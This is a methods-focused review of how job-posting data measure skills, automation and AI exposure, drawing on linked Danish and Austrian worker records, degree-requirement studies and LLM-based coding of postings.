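Tests against human labels can count correct answers as wrong, because annotators rarely list every skill that fits. They typically pick only a handful of ESCO's thousands of skills for each sentence, and the usual scoring treats all the others as equally wrong. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about computer-aided design and drafting, for which the annotator had chosen "use CADD software". A program that answered "use CAD software" would have scored no better than one that answered "design hair style".

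Veys and colleagues had a language model grade possible answers from 0 to 4 by answering up to four yes-or-no questions. These were whether the skill belongs to the same field of work, whether the sentence mentions the activity, whether the skill is specific enough without being a minor detail, and whether it is equivalent to a skill that the annotator chose. They used these grades in a 2026 competition. Among the twelve best teams, the ranking under these grades was almost unrelated to the ranking under the old scoring, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

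To test the language-model judge, the researchers also had a human expert grade 280 pairs of sentences and skills without seeing the model's grades. The two grades matched in 59 percent of cases and were within one grade of each other in 90 percent. The model graded higher than the expert in 29 percent of cases and lower in 12 percent. When the researchers asked the same model for a grade in a single step, it agreed less well with the expert and no longer showed a clear tendency to grade higher. With one version of the single-step prompt, it graded lower than the expert more often than higher. The accuracy figure from a language-model judge therefore depends partly on how the prompt is worded.

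Judges also need ESCO's full definitions. ESCO describes "guide staff" as keeping a team informed about the rules for grants, though the label sounds like general management. A judge given only the label would accept it for any team leader, and a matcher that compared only labels would make the same mistake.

Language-model judges are still useful, because they can grade thousands of cases for the cost of a few hundred human ones. Agreement between them does not prove they are accurate, though. The three judges in the toolkit test agreed on 86 percent of sentences, but one human reader found a skill in 17 of the 50 disputed sentences where all three had found none. It is sensible to have people label a random subset, measure how often the judge wrongly finds a skill or misses one, and adjust its figures accordingly.

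### From error rates to the measured share

Once a researcher has recall and the false-positive rate for a skill, it is easy to work out what they do to its measured share. Let *s* be the true share of postings that ask for the skill, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* postings, *sN* ask for the skill, and the program labels *r* × *sN* of them. The other (1 − *s*)*N* do not ask for it, and the program labels *f* × (1 − *s*)*N* of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the measured share, *m*:

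*m* = *rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)

Suppose a language model codes postings for a skill with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If the true share of postings that ask for the skill rises from 2 to 4 percent between two years, the measured share rises from 2.6 percent (0.8 × 2 + 0.01 × 98) to 4.2 percent (0.8 × 4 + 0.01 × 96). The measured share is too high in both years, but it grows by only about 60 percent while the true share doubles. Even if no employer asked for the skill, the measured share would be 1 percent.

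Updating the model can make the measured share grow even when the true share hasn't changed. Suppose the true share stays at 2 percent while an updated model raises recall to 90 percent and the false-positive rate to 2 percent. The measured share would rise from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, yet anyone who compared only recall would consider the new model an improvement.

Solving the formula for *s* gives a correction:

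*s* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The correction needs error rates for the particular skill and period, not the toolkit's overall precision and recall. For rare skills, it is also very sensitive to the false-positive rate, *f*. Suppose the program wrongly labels five of 500 postings that do not ask for the skill. The estimated false-positive rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent. With a measured share of 4.2 percent and a recall of 80 percent, the true share could then be from 2.4 to 4.8 percent. Narrowing that range means reading several thousand postings that do not mention the skill, which is a good use for a language-model judge whose own error rates have been measured.

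## Comparing advertised skills with the skills workers use

Even perfect coding only captures what the employer wrote. To find out whether the person hired uses those skills, a researcher has to identify that person and learn what they do at work, but postings data don't include the names of the people hired. Daly and colleagues solved this problem in Denmark, where the statistics office can link people's survey answers to their employment records.

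### Linking Danish postings to new employees

The Danish labour force survey asks people to describe the main tasks in their job in their own words. Statistics offices across the EU collect such answers to help assign occupation codes, but they rarely give researchers the text. Daly and colleagues obtained the Danish answers for 2007 to 2017 and kept only respondents who had started their job within the past year. They sorted the words into nine skill categories, using largely the same keyword lists as for postings.

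The researchers could not see which advertisement a worker had answered, so they divided jobs into 228 occupational groups and linked each worker to all of the firm's recent postings in the same group. For example, an accountant who joined a firm in June would be linked to all of that firm's postings for accountants from February to June.

This procedure found a posting for 2,750 of the 13,138 new employees in the survey, or 21 percent. Daly and colleagues attribute the low rate to jobs that private firms fill without advertising, especially when existing staff change occupation. The linked workers closely resembled other new employees, though they were slightly younger and less experienced. But the study provides no evidence on the other four-fifths of new jobs, for which it had no posting to compare.

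Daly and colleagues also excluded manual workers, managers, and public employers, who employ about 30 percent of Danish workers and must by law post every job online. The results therefore cover professionals, technicians, clerks, and service and sales staff in private firms. The Danish data do not show whether postings for machine operators or builders describe the work accurately.

Workers and employers described jobs very differently. Employers listed skills from six of the nine categories on average. Of the linked workers, 72 percent mentioned at least one skill from these categories, and most of those mentioned skills from only one category. Others gave answers that the keyword lists didn't cover, such as "take blood samples".

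### How much agreement to expect by chance

When workers reported one of the nine skill categories as a main skill, the linked postings listed that skill 89 percent of the time on average. But when a posting listed a skill, the worker reported it as a main skill only 14 percent of the time.

The 89 percent is weaker support for postings data than it appears, because employers list so many skills that even a posting linked to the wrong worker would often match. The fair comparison is with the base rate, which is the share of all linked workers whose postings list the skill, whatever the workers reported.

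| Skill category | Workers who reported it | Postings that list it, for those workers | Postings that list it, for all linked workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer (specific) | 142 | 68% | 39% |
| Computer (general) | 172 | 87% | 59% |
| Cognitive | 166 | 85% | 61% |
| Financial | 278 | 85% | 63% |
| Management | 617 | 85% | 74% |
| Writing and language | 52 | 81% | 71% |
| Customer service | 948 | 93% | 87% |
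| Social | 141 | 92% | 90% |
| Character | 126 | 98% | 97% |

Job postings are informative about workers' specific computer skills. Of the 142 workers who reported such a skill, about 97 had a posting that asked for one, compared with 55 expected at the base rate. For social skills, the match was 91.5 percent against a base rate of 90 percent, a difference of about two workers out of 141. For character skills, it was 97.6 percent against 97 percent, a difference of about one worker.

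The base rates in the table average about 76 percent if each worker is weighted equally within each category, so giving every worker a posting at random would have produced a match about three-quarters of the time. Linking workers to their own firm's postings removed roughly half of the remaining misses. Daly and colleagues reached a similar figure by simulation. They found a relationship about 45 percent as strong as it would have been if postings had listed every skill that workers reported.

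When nearly every posting lists a skill, the match rate can't rise much above the base rate, so the few postings that omit the skill are also worth checking. About 18 percent of workers whose postings did not mention customer service reported it as a main skill, compared with 37 percent of workers whose postings did. The customer service label is therefore more informative than the small gap in the table suggests. The social skills label is also uninformative by this comparison, because about 5 percent of workers reported a social skill whether or not their postings asked for one.

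A regression that includes all nine advertised skills gives similar results. Workers whose postings listed customer service were 28.5 percentage points more likely to report using it. The difference was 13.1 points for financial skills and 2.4 points for social skills, with a standard error of 1.9 for the latter. The correlation for social skills is therefore not statistically significant, although Daly and colleagues describe character skills as the only exception to a pattern of positive and significant correlations.

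They conclude that using postings to study skill use is "generally a valid empirical strategy". The base rates support the narrower claim that postings are informative about software, finance and cognitive skills in the occupations studied, and somewhat informative about management, writing and customer service. For social and character skills, the study offers almost no evidence that a posting with the label describes a different job from one without it. This may be because the categories are saturated rather than because of what employers write, and a shorter list of social keywords might work better.

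### Postings as the extensive margin

Daly and colleagues interpret postings as measuring whether a job needs a skill at all (the extensive margin) and workers' reports as measuring how much the job depends on it (the intensive margin). Suppose an employer lists a skill whenever the job's need for it exceeds a low threshold, *a*, and a worker reports it only when the need exceeds a higher threshold, *b*. If nobody made mistakes, every skill a worker reported would also appear in the posting, and the share of advertised skills that workers report would be the share that their jobs use intensively. On this reading, the 14 percent is not a sign that postings are wrong.

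The survey can test only half of this interpretation, because it can reveal skills that workers use and employers leave out, but not skills that employers list and nobody uses. Someone who negotiates with suppliers once a month and someone who never does would both omit negotiation from a list of their main tasks. The figure could still be 14 percent if employers padded every posting with skills they would merely like to have. To measure padding, researchers would need to ask each new employee about every skill in the posting.

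About one worker in ten reported a main skill that the posting did not list. Firms may have failed to find the person they wanted and hired someone with different skills, in which case these workers might leave sooner or earn less than the rest. Daly and colleagues found no significant difference in pay or in the chance of staying one, two or three years, and concluded that the mismatches were measurement error. The evidence on how long workers stayed is fairly weak, since the estimate for staying at least a year is compatible with a drop of about five percentage points.

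Posting length is better evidence for their conclusion. Postings that listed the worker's main skill contained 53 percent more keywords than those that omitted it. Some employers write less, and a short posting is more likely to leave out something the job requires.

The researchers also extended the window for linking postings to workers from three to eight months, which cut the share of workers with an unadvertised main skill from 11.1 to 9.6 percent. The share would be expected to fall even if the extra postings were irrelevant, because a skill counted as advertised if any linked posting mentioned it. In a stricter check limited to the 37 percent of workers with a single linked posting, the correlations were generally similar, but stronger for financial and computer skills and weaker for customer service.

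### Advertised skills, reported skills and pay

The difference between needing a skill and depending on it matters for estimates of what employers pay for skills. Daly and colleagues related hourly pay in the first year of a job to both advertised and reported skills. The table shows their results for five categories, controlling for year, municipality, age, experience, education and gender.

| Skill category | Pay difference if the posting lists it | Further difference if the worker reports it as a main skill |
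|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | +4.3% | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Management | +2.2% (not significant) | +9.5% |
| Writing and language | −0.9% (not significant) | −7.7% |
| Customer service | −1.0% (not significant) | −2.4% (borderline) |
| Character | −9.3% | +9.1% |

Nearly three-quarters of linked workers had postings that listed management skills, but only about a fifth reported management as a main skill, and they received most of the extra pay. A researcher with postings alone would see only the average extra pay across the two groups, 3.2 percent. That figure is correct as an average, but it would badly understate the value of management skills to someone who spends the day managing. People who manage may also differ in other ways that employers pay for.

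For character skills, the advertised and reported measures have opposite signs. Daly and colleagues suggest that employers ask for traits like "good mood" in lower-paid jobs and take them for granted in higher-paid ones. If so, the character label partly measures which employers mention these traits.

Adding the reported skills raised the share of pay variation explained from 25 to 35 percent in a regression without controls for age, experience, education and gender. With those controls, the share rose only from 61 to 62 percent, so a researcher who can link postings to detailed worker records loses little without a survey.

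Most researchers have only the postings, so Daly and colleagues tried to recover the missing information from the text. They counted keywords, grouped postings with similar skills, and accounted for combinations of skills and the number of categories listed. The yes-or-no label for social skills was unrelated to pay, but postings with one standard deviation more social keywords than average were associated with about 10 percent higher pay. Even with keyword counts included, adding the workers' own reports raised the share of variation in pay explained from 30 to 37 percent, adjusted for the number of variables. How often an employer mentions a skill is evidently only a rough guide to how much the job depends on it.

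### Occupation averages and individual jobs

Most earlier checks compared occupations because researchers could not link postings to individual workers. They calculated the share of an occupation's postings that listed a skill and tested whether that share rose with the occupation's survey score.

Daly and colleagues use a small example to show how far correlation across occupations can differ from agreement for individuals. Suppose a skill appears in 40 percent of the postings for one occupation and 80 percent for another, while 1 percent of workers in the first and 2 percent in the second use it as their main skill. Both measures double from the first occupation to the second, so the correlation is 1. Any two points that rise together have a correlation of 1, but so would fifty occupations that all followed the same ratio.

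If each occupation has 1,000 workers, 10 in the first and 20 in the second use the skill as their main one. If these workers are exactly as likely as others in their occupation to have a posting that lists the skill, 4 of the 10 and 16 of the 20 will have one. That is 67 percent, compared with 60 percent of all 2,000 workers. Across individuals, the correlation between using the skill as the main one and having a posting that lists it is about 0.02.

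Suppose instead that the postings of all thirty workers list the skill. Then 30 of the 1,200 workers with such a posting, or 2.5 percent, use it as their main skill, compared with none of the other 800. Daly and colleagues give this difference of 0.025 as the highest possible individual correlation. Strictly, it is a regression coefficient, and the correlation would be about 0.10. Both are small because far more workers have postings that list the skill than use it as their main skill.

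A measure can therefore pass an occupation-level check without containing any information about how jobs within an occupation differ. For example, a program that only filled in the usual skills for each job title would pass.

Job postings can still be useful for comparing occupations when advertised skills correlate only weakly with the skills individual workers use, because random errors largely cancel out in averages. Researchers need to check the match at the level at which they will use the data.

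The estimated relationship between social skills and pay can depend on whether the data describe individual workers or group averages. Deming and Kahn averaged US postings by occupation and city, and found that social skills were strongly related to pay before they added controls. The corresponding Danish estimate for individual workers was close to zero, although the estimates for cognitive skills were almost identical, at 0.113 and 0.114. Differences between the countries probably don't fully explain the gap, because Mathias Jensen, one of the researchers on the Danish study, found results similar to the American ones in related work when he averaged the Danish data in the same way. The researchers suggest that averages can reflect the benefits a worker's social skills bring to colleagues. Averages can also reflect other differences between well-paid and badly paid occupations.

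### Austrian postings linked to starting pay

*Skill Demand and Wages* (Ziegler, 2021) had a far larger sample and linked vacancies to workers more firmly, but its data did not describe the work itself. It used 1.57 million vacancies that Austria's public employment service advertised from 2014 to 2019. Ziegler searched the text for 14 skills and found an average of 1.5 per posting. About 30 percent of postings listed none, so these labels were much less saturated than the Danish ones.

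Austrian employers have had to state minimum pay in their advertisements since 2011, so Ziegler could compare advertised skills with the pay offered for the same job. For the 13 percent of vacancies that the employment service filled, its records also identify the person hired. Ziegler found 90 percent of these hires in social security records by looking for a job that started close to the date the vacancy was filled. This gave actual first-year earnings for about 136,000 full-time hires.

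The table shows pay differences in percent between jobs that are alike in firm, occupation, district, and required education and experience.

| Skills in the posting | Posted pay, all full-time vacancies | Posted pay, linked vacancies | Actual starting pay, linked vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional skill | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Analytical | +2.2 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| Communication | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
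| Managerial | +6.7 | +4.4 | +3.7 |
| Other hard skills | +1.1 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Other soft skills | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Posted pay is often only the legal minimum from a collective agreement, and new employees earned 24 percent more than the posted amount on average. The skills listed in postings were related to actual pay in much the same way as to posted pay. This is good evidence that employers who list managerial or analytical skills are describing something they pay for. It is not evidence that the people hired used those skills, because a firm might also pay more to attract stronger applicants.

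The Austrian results also show that most of the relationship between skills and pay comes from differences between occupations. With only basic controls, each additional skill was associated with 3.8 percent higher posted pay. Within the same occupation, the figure was 0.8 percent, and it fell to 0.6 percent after also controlling for firm and education.

The linked vacancies were not typical of full-time vacancies. Their posted pay was about 10 percent lower, and only 6 percent required more than vocational training, compared with 19 percent overall. Ziegler therefore repeated the analysis of posted pay with 41,374 advertisements from a commercial job board, where employers asked for more skills and offered higher pay. Each additional skill was associated with about 1.4 percent higher posted pay, and managerial skills again had the largest effect. The estimate may be larger partly because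 the controls were cruder, as the job board sorted jobs into only 20 occupational groups.

### O\*NET and worker surveys as benchmarks

Researchers without linked data usually compare postings with O\*NET, so errors in O\*NET affect how accurate the postings appear. Meisenbacher and colleagues report that O\*NET averages 71 observations per occupation, all from one point in time. If half of 71 bookkeepers said they used a particular program, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The oldest data come from 2006. If recent postings differ from ratings that old, the postings may be right, because the job may have changed since the survey.

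O\*NET is an even weaker benchmark for change over time. Its senior staff told Handel that they design it to describe occupations at one point in time and have no mandate to track how they change. They re-rate occupations irregularly and revise the list of occupations, so a difference between two editions may not reflect a change in the work. The scores also don't all come directly from workers. According to Meisenbacher and colleagues, O\*NET partly derives its scores for skills and abilities from theoretical links to work activities.

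The scales are hard to interpret. On one of them, workers rate the level of estimating their job requires from 1 to 7. The examples beside the scale include judging the size of furniture to be crated, the time needed to evacuate a city, and the amount of natural resources under the oceans. Handel points out that nobody can say how the work in a job rated 3 differs from the work in one rated 4. A correlation between postings and these scores shows that both rank occupations similarly, but it doesn't show that either measures the amount of skill correctly.

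Surveys of workers have problems of their own when the questions are vague. In a 2015 RAND survey of American workers, 70 percent said their main job involved complex tasks. Handel notes that each person has to decide what "complex" means and may judge their own job generously. When asked in general terms about dealing with other people, the vast majority of workers call it very important, almost regardless of their job. Trained analysts who rate the same jobs distinguish more sharply between them.

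Social skills are hard to validate because nearly every Danish employer asks for them and nearly every worker agrees that they matter. If both measures are close to 100 percent, they will agree for almost every job without identifying the jobs that depend on social skills. Handel recommends asking about specific behaviour, measured in hours or frequency for example, so that two workers who do the same thing give the same answer. The open-ended Danish question also avoids vague scales, but it misses tasks that the keyword lists do not recognise.

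### Degree requirements and actual hires

Education is easier to check than skills, because a person either has a degree or doesn't. Handel cites Burning Glass figures showing that employers asked for a degree in 65 percent of postings for administrative assistants, while only 19 percent of people in the job had one. Burning Glass interpreted the gap as employers raising their requirements. Handel suggests the requirement may be aspirational, with little effect on who gets the job. The 19 percent also includes people hired decades ago, so a comparison with new hires would be fairer.

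In *Skills-Based Hiring*, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) compared job postings with actual hiring at large US firms that had stopped asking for degrees for some roles. They defined a role as one occupation at one employer and identified about 770,000 roles in Lightcast postings. About 27,000 of these dropped a degree requirement between 2014 and 2023. For 11,300 of them, they used a database of 65 million online career histories to see who was hired before and after the change, and compared these roles with similar ones at similar firms.

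After firms dropped degree requirements, the share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. About 45 percent of the firms showed no meaningful change in hiring. Another 18 percent hired more people without degrees at first, then went back to their old pattern. The remaining 37 percent increased their share of hires without degrees by about 18 points and accounted for nearly all of the overall change. Dropping the requirements led to an estimated 97,000 additional hires of people without degrees in 2023, out of 77 million hires.

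Some firms whose hiring did not change may never have dropped their degree requirements. If a program misses the requirement in a reworded posting, the role will seem to no longer require a degree, and hiring will stay the same. Other firms may have been hiring people without degrees all along. The firms with unchanged hiring started with a somewhat larger share of such hires than the rest, which suggests that their old postings overstated what they required. The national estimate is even rougher because it applies results from large firms to the whole economy.

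Later evidence is consistent with this. According to a summary by the consultancy Innovative Human Capital, *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) found virtually no correlation, across more than 1,000 large US employers, between asking for non-degree credentials, such as professional certificates, in postings and hiring people who had them. *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that removing degree requirements raised the hiring of workers with these credentials by only 2 percentage points. It also reports that 76 percent of employers said they preferred candidates with a bachelor's degree even when the job did not require one.

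Studies that measure only job postings can therefore overstate what a policy achieved. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that degree requirements in US states that had promised to remove them fell by 2.5 percentage points for each additional year of the policy, and suggests that this expanded access to government jobs. But if state agencies behaved like the average firm in Sigelman and colleagues' sample, a fall of 2.5 points would lead to about one additional hire without a degree per 1,000 hires, or four or five if they behaved like the firms that changed most.

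## Inferring automation from changes in posted tasks and skills

Researchers have to infer automation from changes in the tasks and skills listed in job postings, because employers don't announce there that a machine has taken over part of the work. If a plumbing supplier buys software that matches invoices to orders, its next advertisement for a bookkeeper may leave out invoices or ask for someone who knows the software. But the advertisement may also leave out invoices because the owner gave the task to another employee, hired an outside firm to do it, or decided it was too obvious to mention. Studies of automation therefore need evidence from outside the postings, or a comparison in which automation and the other explanations predict different results.

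### Routine tasks in newspaper advertisements

The longest series comes from newspaper advertisements that Atalay and colleagues collected. Between 1950 and 2000, the frequency of words for routine cognitive tasks fell by more than half. Words for routine manual tasks declined even more steeply, while words for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as dealing with customers, rose from 5.0 to 7.1 per thousand. Autor, Levy and Murnane's model predicts this pattern.

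If a word for a task went out of fashion, the task itself would seem to have died out. To guard against this, Atalay and colleagues started with a list of task words that an economist had drawn up for a German survey, and used a program to add words that occur in similar contexts. They trained the program on online postings from 2012 and 2016 as well as on the newspapers, so that it could match older and newer terms for the same task. Because such a program also adds some wrong words, they repeated the analysis with the original, narrower list, and still found that most of the change took place within jobs.

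The finding that 88 percent of the change occurred within job titles matters for automation because machines that only eliminated whole jobs would leave the remaining advertisements unchanged. Errors in occupation codes can inflate such a figure, since an advertisement under the wrong occupation can make a shift between occupations look like a change within one. The researchers' program made many such errors, matching the six-digit code only 36 percent of the time on modern postings that already had codes. But most of the change is also within jobs when they compare job titles, which come straight from the advertisements and need no code.

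Routine jobs might also have moved from newspapers to other channels, such as employment agencies. In that case, unemployed people who had done routine work should have become less likely than others to look for jobs in newspapers, but Atalay and colleagues found no such trend. They also found no sign that their reliance on big-city papers drove the results. The number of words not found in a dictionary showed no trend, so worsening scans are unlikely to explain the results.

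None of these checks shows that machines were the cause. A firm that moves production abroad also stops advertising for routine work, and employers may have stopped naming routine duties that every applicant expected. Earlier case studies of managers, machinists and cashiers provide some outside support, since they described changes in the work similar to those in the advertisements. In a related paper, the same researchers counted mentions of 48 technologies alongside the task words. They argue that new technologies usually raised demand for analytic tasks relative to other tasks, with exceptions such as Microsoft Office. This is closer to a test of automation because it measures mentions of technologies as well as tasks, although it still relies on what employers chose to write.

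### Stricter requirements after the Great Recession

Comparing places over a few years leaves less time for language to change. Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared US metropolitan areas hit hard by the Great Recession of 2007–2009 with less affected areas. They predicted each area's loss of demand from its mix of industries. Skill requirements in postings rose more in the hard-hit areas, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015.

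They interpret this as routine-biased technological change, in which machines and overseas suppliers replace routine work and firms hire more skilled people to work with the new technology. Requirements rose most in routine cognitive occupations, which include much clerical work, and wages in these occupations grew relative to others. Areas and firms where requirements rose more also invested more in capital. According to Caitlin Dutta, who summarised the study for the Richmond Fed, they favour the explanation that the recession closed less productive firms that had not adopted the technology. Change would then come in bursts. The Upjohn Institute, where Hershbein works, quotes their warning that many workers may find their skills out of date at the same time.

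A simpler explanation for rising requirements is that when many people are out of work, an employer can ask for a degree and still fill the job. *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) attributes 18 to 25 percent of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010 to the growing number of unemployed workers.

In one study of 36.2 million Burning Glass postings from 2007, 2010 and 2012, the share asking for a bachelor's degree was about 13 percent in 2007 and rose by more than ten percentage points by 2010. Within detailed occupations, a one-point larger rise in a state's unemployment rate was associated with an additional rise of 0.64 points in the share of postings asking for a degree and 0.84 points in the share asking for four or more years of experience.

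States that lost more jobs may also have lost particular kinds of employer, so Modestino, Shoag and Ballance also compared postings for the same job title at the same firm in the same state. The estimates were about 0.5 points for both degrees and experience. This comparison excludes the roughly half of postings that did not name the employer, but it removes any effect of firms closing, so closures cannot explain the whole rise in requirements.

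Unemployment could still rise in the same places where firms were adopting new technology. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers used the withdrawal of US troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which added 200,000 to 300,000 veterans to the labour force each year. Veterans may settle where there is work, so one version of the test assigned them to their state of birth. Requirements rose more in the states and occupations that received more veterans, and the effects were of the same order of magnitude as the earlier estimates. This is the best evidence that employers became choosier, because the troop withdrawals were unrelated to local firms' software purchases.

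### Which evidence separates technology from choosiness?

Later papers often attribute a third of the rise in the share of postings asking for a degree to choosier employers, but the figure varies with the method. The state comparison implies that a five-point rise in unemployment raised the share by 3.2 points, or up to 30 percent of the total rise. The 2015 version of *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance) also put the figure at roughly 30 percent, while the published version puts it at 18 to 25 percent. *No Longer Qualified?* (Modestino, Burke and colleagues, 2023) rounds it up to one-third and treats the other two-thirds as possibly structural. It also cites a separate finding that demand for degrees fell between 2010 and 2014 by about a third of its initial rise.

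If employers raised their requirements mainly because they could be choosy, they should have relaxed them once applicants became scarce. In the 200 million postings that Modestino, Burke and colleagues analysed, only 10 percent of the average rise within occupations had reversed by 2019, when unemployment was very low. This is strong evidence against choosiness as the main explanation, at least if employers update their requirements. But an employer who added a degree requirement to a template in 2010 and forgot about it would produce the same persistence without any new technology.

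Data on wages and investment help distinguish new technology from other reasons that posted skills change. An employer that raises its requirements only because more people are applying has little reason to pay more, and old text left in a job-ad template does not lead a firm to buy equipment. Hershbein and Kahn found rises in both relative wages and capital investment, and Modestino, Burke and colleagues found that lasting increases in degree requirements often came with more demand for software skills. These are correlations, however, and a firm that is doing well may buy equipment and hire graduates without replacing any routine task.

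An earlier version of *No Longer Qualified?* reported that the rise in degree requirements lasted in high-skill occupations but was temporary in middle-skill ones, which usually include clerical work. This fits the technology explanation poorly, because clerical jobs should have kept their higher requirements if machines that replace routine work drove the lasting change. Part of the conflict comes from how "temporary" is defined. The earlier version counted a rise as temporary if the share of postings requiring a degree later fell by more than 2.5 points, so an occupation that gained eight points and lost three would count as temporary despite keeping most of the rise. The revised version uses a cut-off of a tenth of the original rise, so an occupation that kept 85 percent of it would also count as temporary.

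The data also changed. Burning Glass has no postings for 2008 and 2009, so every estimate of the jump compares postings from before and after that gap. Deming and Noray (2020) note in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* that a larger share of postings stated an education requirement in 2019 than in 2007. If 30 of 100 postings state a requirement and half of those ask for a degree, the measured share asking for a degree is 15 percent. If 50 later state a requirement and half of those still ask for a degree, the share rises to 25 percent, although employers may want exactly the same people. Comparing states or cities removes this problem only if records became more complete at the same rate everywhere.

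Together, the studies suggest that employers' choosiness explains perhaps a fifth to a third of the rise up to 2010, and that technology explains some of the rest. Technology's share is unknown because the rest also includes the effects of job-ad templates that were never updated and of changes in the data.

### Rating AI exposure posting by posting

Degree requirements are an indirect sign of automation, since a job can need a degree for many reasons. A more direct approach is to rate the tasks in each posting by whether a machine could do them. AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up, as rated by a researcher or a model. Most earlier measures gave each occupation one fixed score.

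Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, rated individual postings instead. They started with more than 188 million US postings that Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025, and drew a random 5 percent within each combination of occupation, industry and seniority, for a sample of 9.4 million. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, listed three to ten tasks from each posting's text. They instructed it to extract only tasks in that posting and not to infer the usual duties from the job title.

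A second model, GPT-5 nano, then sorted each task by its exposure to AI. A task is directly exposed if a single off-the-shelf AI tool could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, indirectly exposed if this would need extra software built around the tool, and otherwise unexposed. Directly exposed tasks count as 1 and indirectly exposed tasks as 0.5, and tasks linked to specialised skills have double weight.

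One posting for a retail sales associate listed seven tasks. Only monitoring stock levels was exposed, and the exposure was indirect, which counts as half. That task has a weight of 2 out of 11, so the posting's exposure should be 0.5 × 2/11, or 0.09. The published table gives 0.07, which is the result without the weights. A posting for a senior technical consultant scored 0.87.

Average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 after, equivalent to about one task in 67 changing from directly exposed to unexposed. With roughly 520,000 sampled postings per quarter, chance would explain very little of the fall. The same two models rated the postings from every year, so the change must come from the mix of postings or their text, not from improvements in AI.

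### Splitting the change between hiring and rewriting

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues used a method that demographers developed to compare death rates between populations with different age structures. They divided postings into cells, each covering one occupation, industry and seniority level. If *w* is a cell's share of postings and *E* its average exposure, with 0 for the 2021 baseline and 1 for the later period, the change in average exposure is

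Σ(*w*₁ − *w*₀)*E*₀ + Σ*w*₀(*E*₁ − *E*₀) + Σ(*w*₁ − *w*₀)(*E*₁ − *E*₀)

The first sum is the effect of hiring shifts, with each cell's exposure held at its old level. The second is the effect of changed text, with the old mix of jobs. The last is the interaction, which corrects for both happening at once. Here is an invented labour market with two occupations:

| Occupation | Share of postings, before | Exposure, before | Share of postings, after | Exposure, after |
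|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 50% | 0.60 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Cooks | 50% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.20 |
| All | 100% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.32 |

Average exposure falls by 0.08. The hiring shift contributes −0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.04, because employers post fewer jobs for bookkeepers and more for cooks. Changed text contributes 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, because bookkeeper postings now describe less exposed work. The text calculation uses bookkeepers' original 50 percent share of postings, but their share is now 40 percent, so the interaction adds −0.1 × (−0.1) = +0.01.

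The three components are 50, 62.5 and −12.5 percent of the 0.08 fall. Wang and colleagues instead ignore the signs and divide the size of each component by the sum of the sizes. In the example, the sizes are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.01, so the shares would be 40, 50 and 10 percent. Their published shares for the third quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2025 are 52 percent for hiring shifts, 39 percent for changed text and 9 percent for the interaction.

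The paper's abstract describes these as shares of the decline, which is exact only if all three components were negative in every quarter. Hiring shifts and changed text both lowered exposure throughout this period. If the interaction had always raised exposure, hiring shifts would account for about 63 percent of the net fall and changed text for 48 percent, and the interaction would offset 10 percent. In either case, hiring shifts contributed the most, followed by changed text.

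The split differs by seniority. Among senior postings, hiring shifts account for 71 percent and changed text for 24 percent. Among junior postings, the shares are 60 and 18 percent, and among intermediate postings they are nearly equal, at 48 and 45 percent. However, "intermediate" includes every posting without clearly junior or senior wording, which is 87 percent of the sample, so some of the differences between levels may reflect how employers word job titles.

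### Did AI cause the shift in hiring?

Exposure began to fall too early for AI to explain the whole decline. On a scale of 0 to 100, it was 1.7 points above its 2021 level in the first quarter of 2022 and 0.3 points above in the last quarter, when ChatGPT was released. It then dropped to 1.8 points below the 2021 level in the third quarter of 2023, recovered to 0.6 below a year later and fell to 2.0 below in the second quarter of 2025. More than a third of the decline between early 2022 and mid-2025 had therefore happened by the quarter of ChatGPT's release.

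Rising interest rates are a rival explanation. Wang and colleagues cite Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that postings for highly exposed occupations started to decline before ChatGPT's release, around the time the Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply. Many of these occupations are in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to interest rates.

To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation within each industry and held the size of each industry fixed. The effect of hiring shifts shrank somewhat but was still negative from the third quarter of 2023, and the effect of changed text changed little. The test removes the effect of a bank cutting all its hiring by a fifth, but not of a bank responding to higher rates by cutting software projects and keeping its branches staffed. The second response changes the mix of occupations within finance.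 Hiring shifts are therefore weak evidence of automation, even though they are the largest component.

### Does rewritten text mean redesigned work?

The 39 percent is more interesting because interest rates are less likely to change the tasks in a posting for the same kind of job. Wang and colleagues call this component job redesign, but their cells do not follow individual employers. If small accounting firms, whose bookkeepers do a bit of everything, started posting more often while large firms posted less, the average text for bookkeepers in that industry would change even if no firm had altered any jobs. Comparing postings for the same job title at the same firm, as *Upskilling* does, would show how much of the component remains after removing such shifts.

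Remote work has a similar effect. The share of remote postings fell from 6.1 to 5.1 percent after ChatGPT's release, and remote postings have much higher exposure than others, partly because remote work is more common in highly exposed occupations. The cells don't distinguish remote jobs from office jobs, so if an employer replaces a remote job with an office job in the same occupation, any resulting change in exposure counts as redesign.

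The effect of changed text turned negative in the third quarter of 2023. Wang and colleagues point out that AI tools designed for companies became available at about that time, but AI-drafted postings, which tend to be vaguer, also began to spread that year. A vaguer posting gives the first model fewer specific tasks to extract, which could raise or lower measured exposure.

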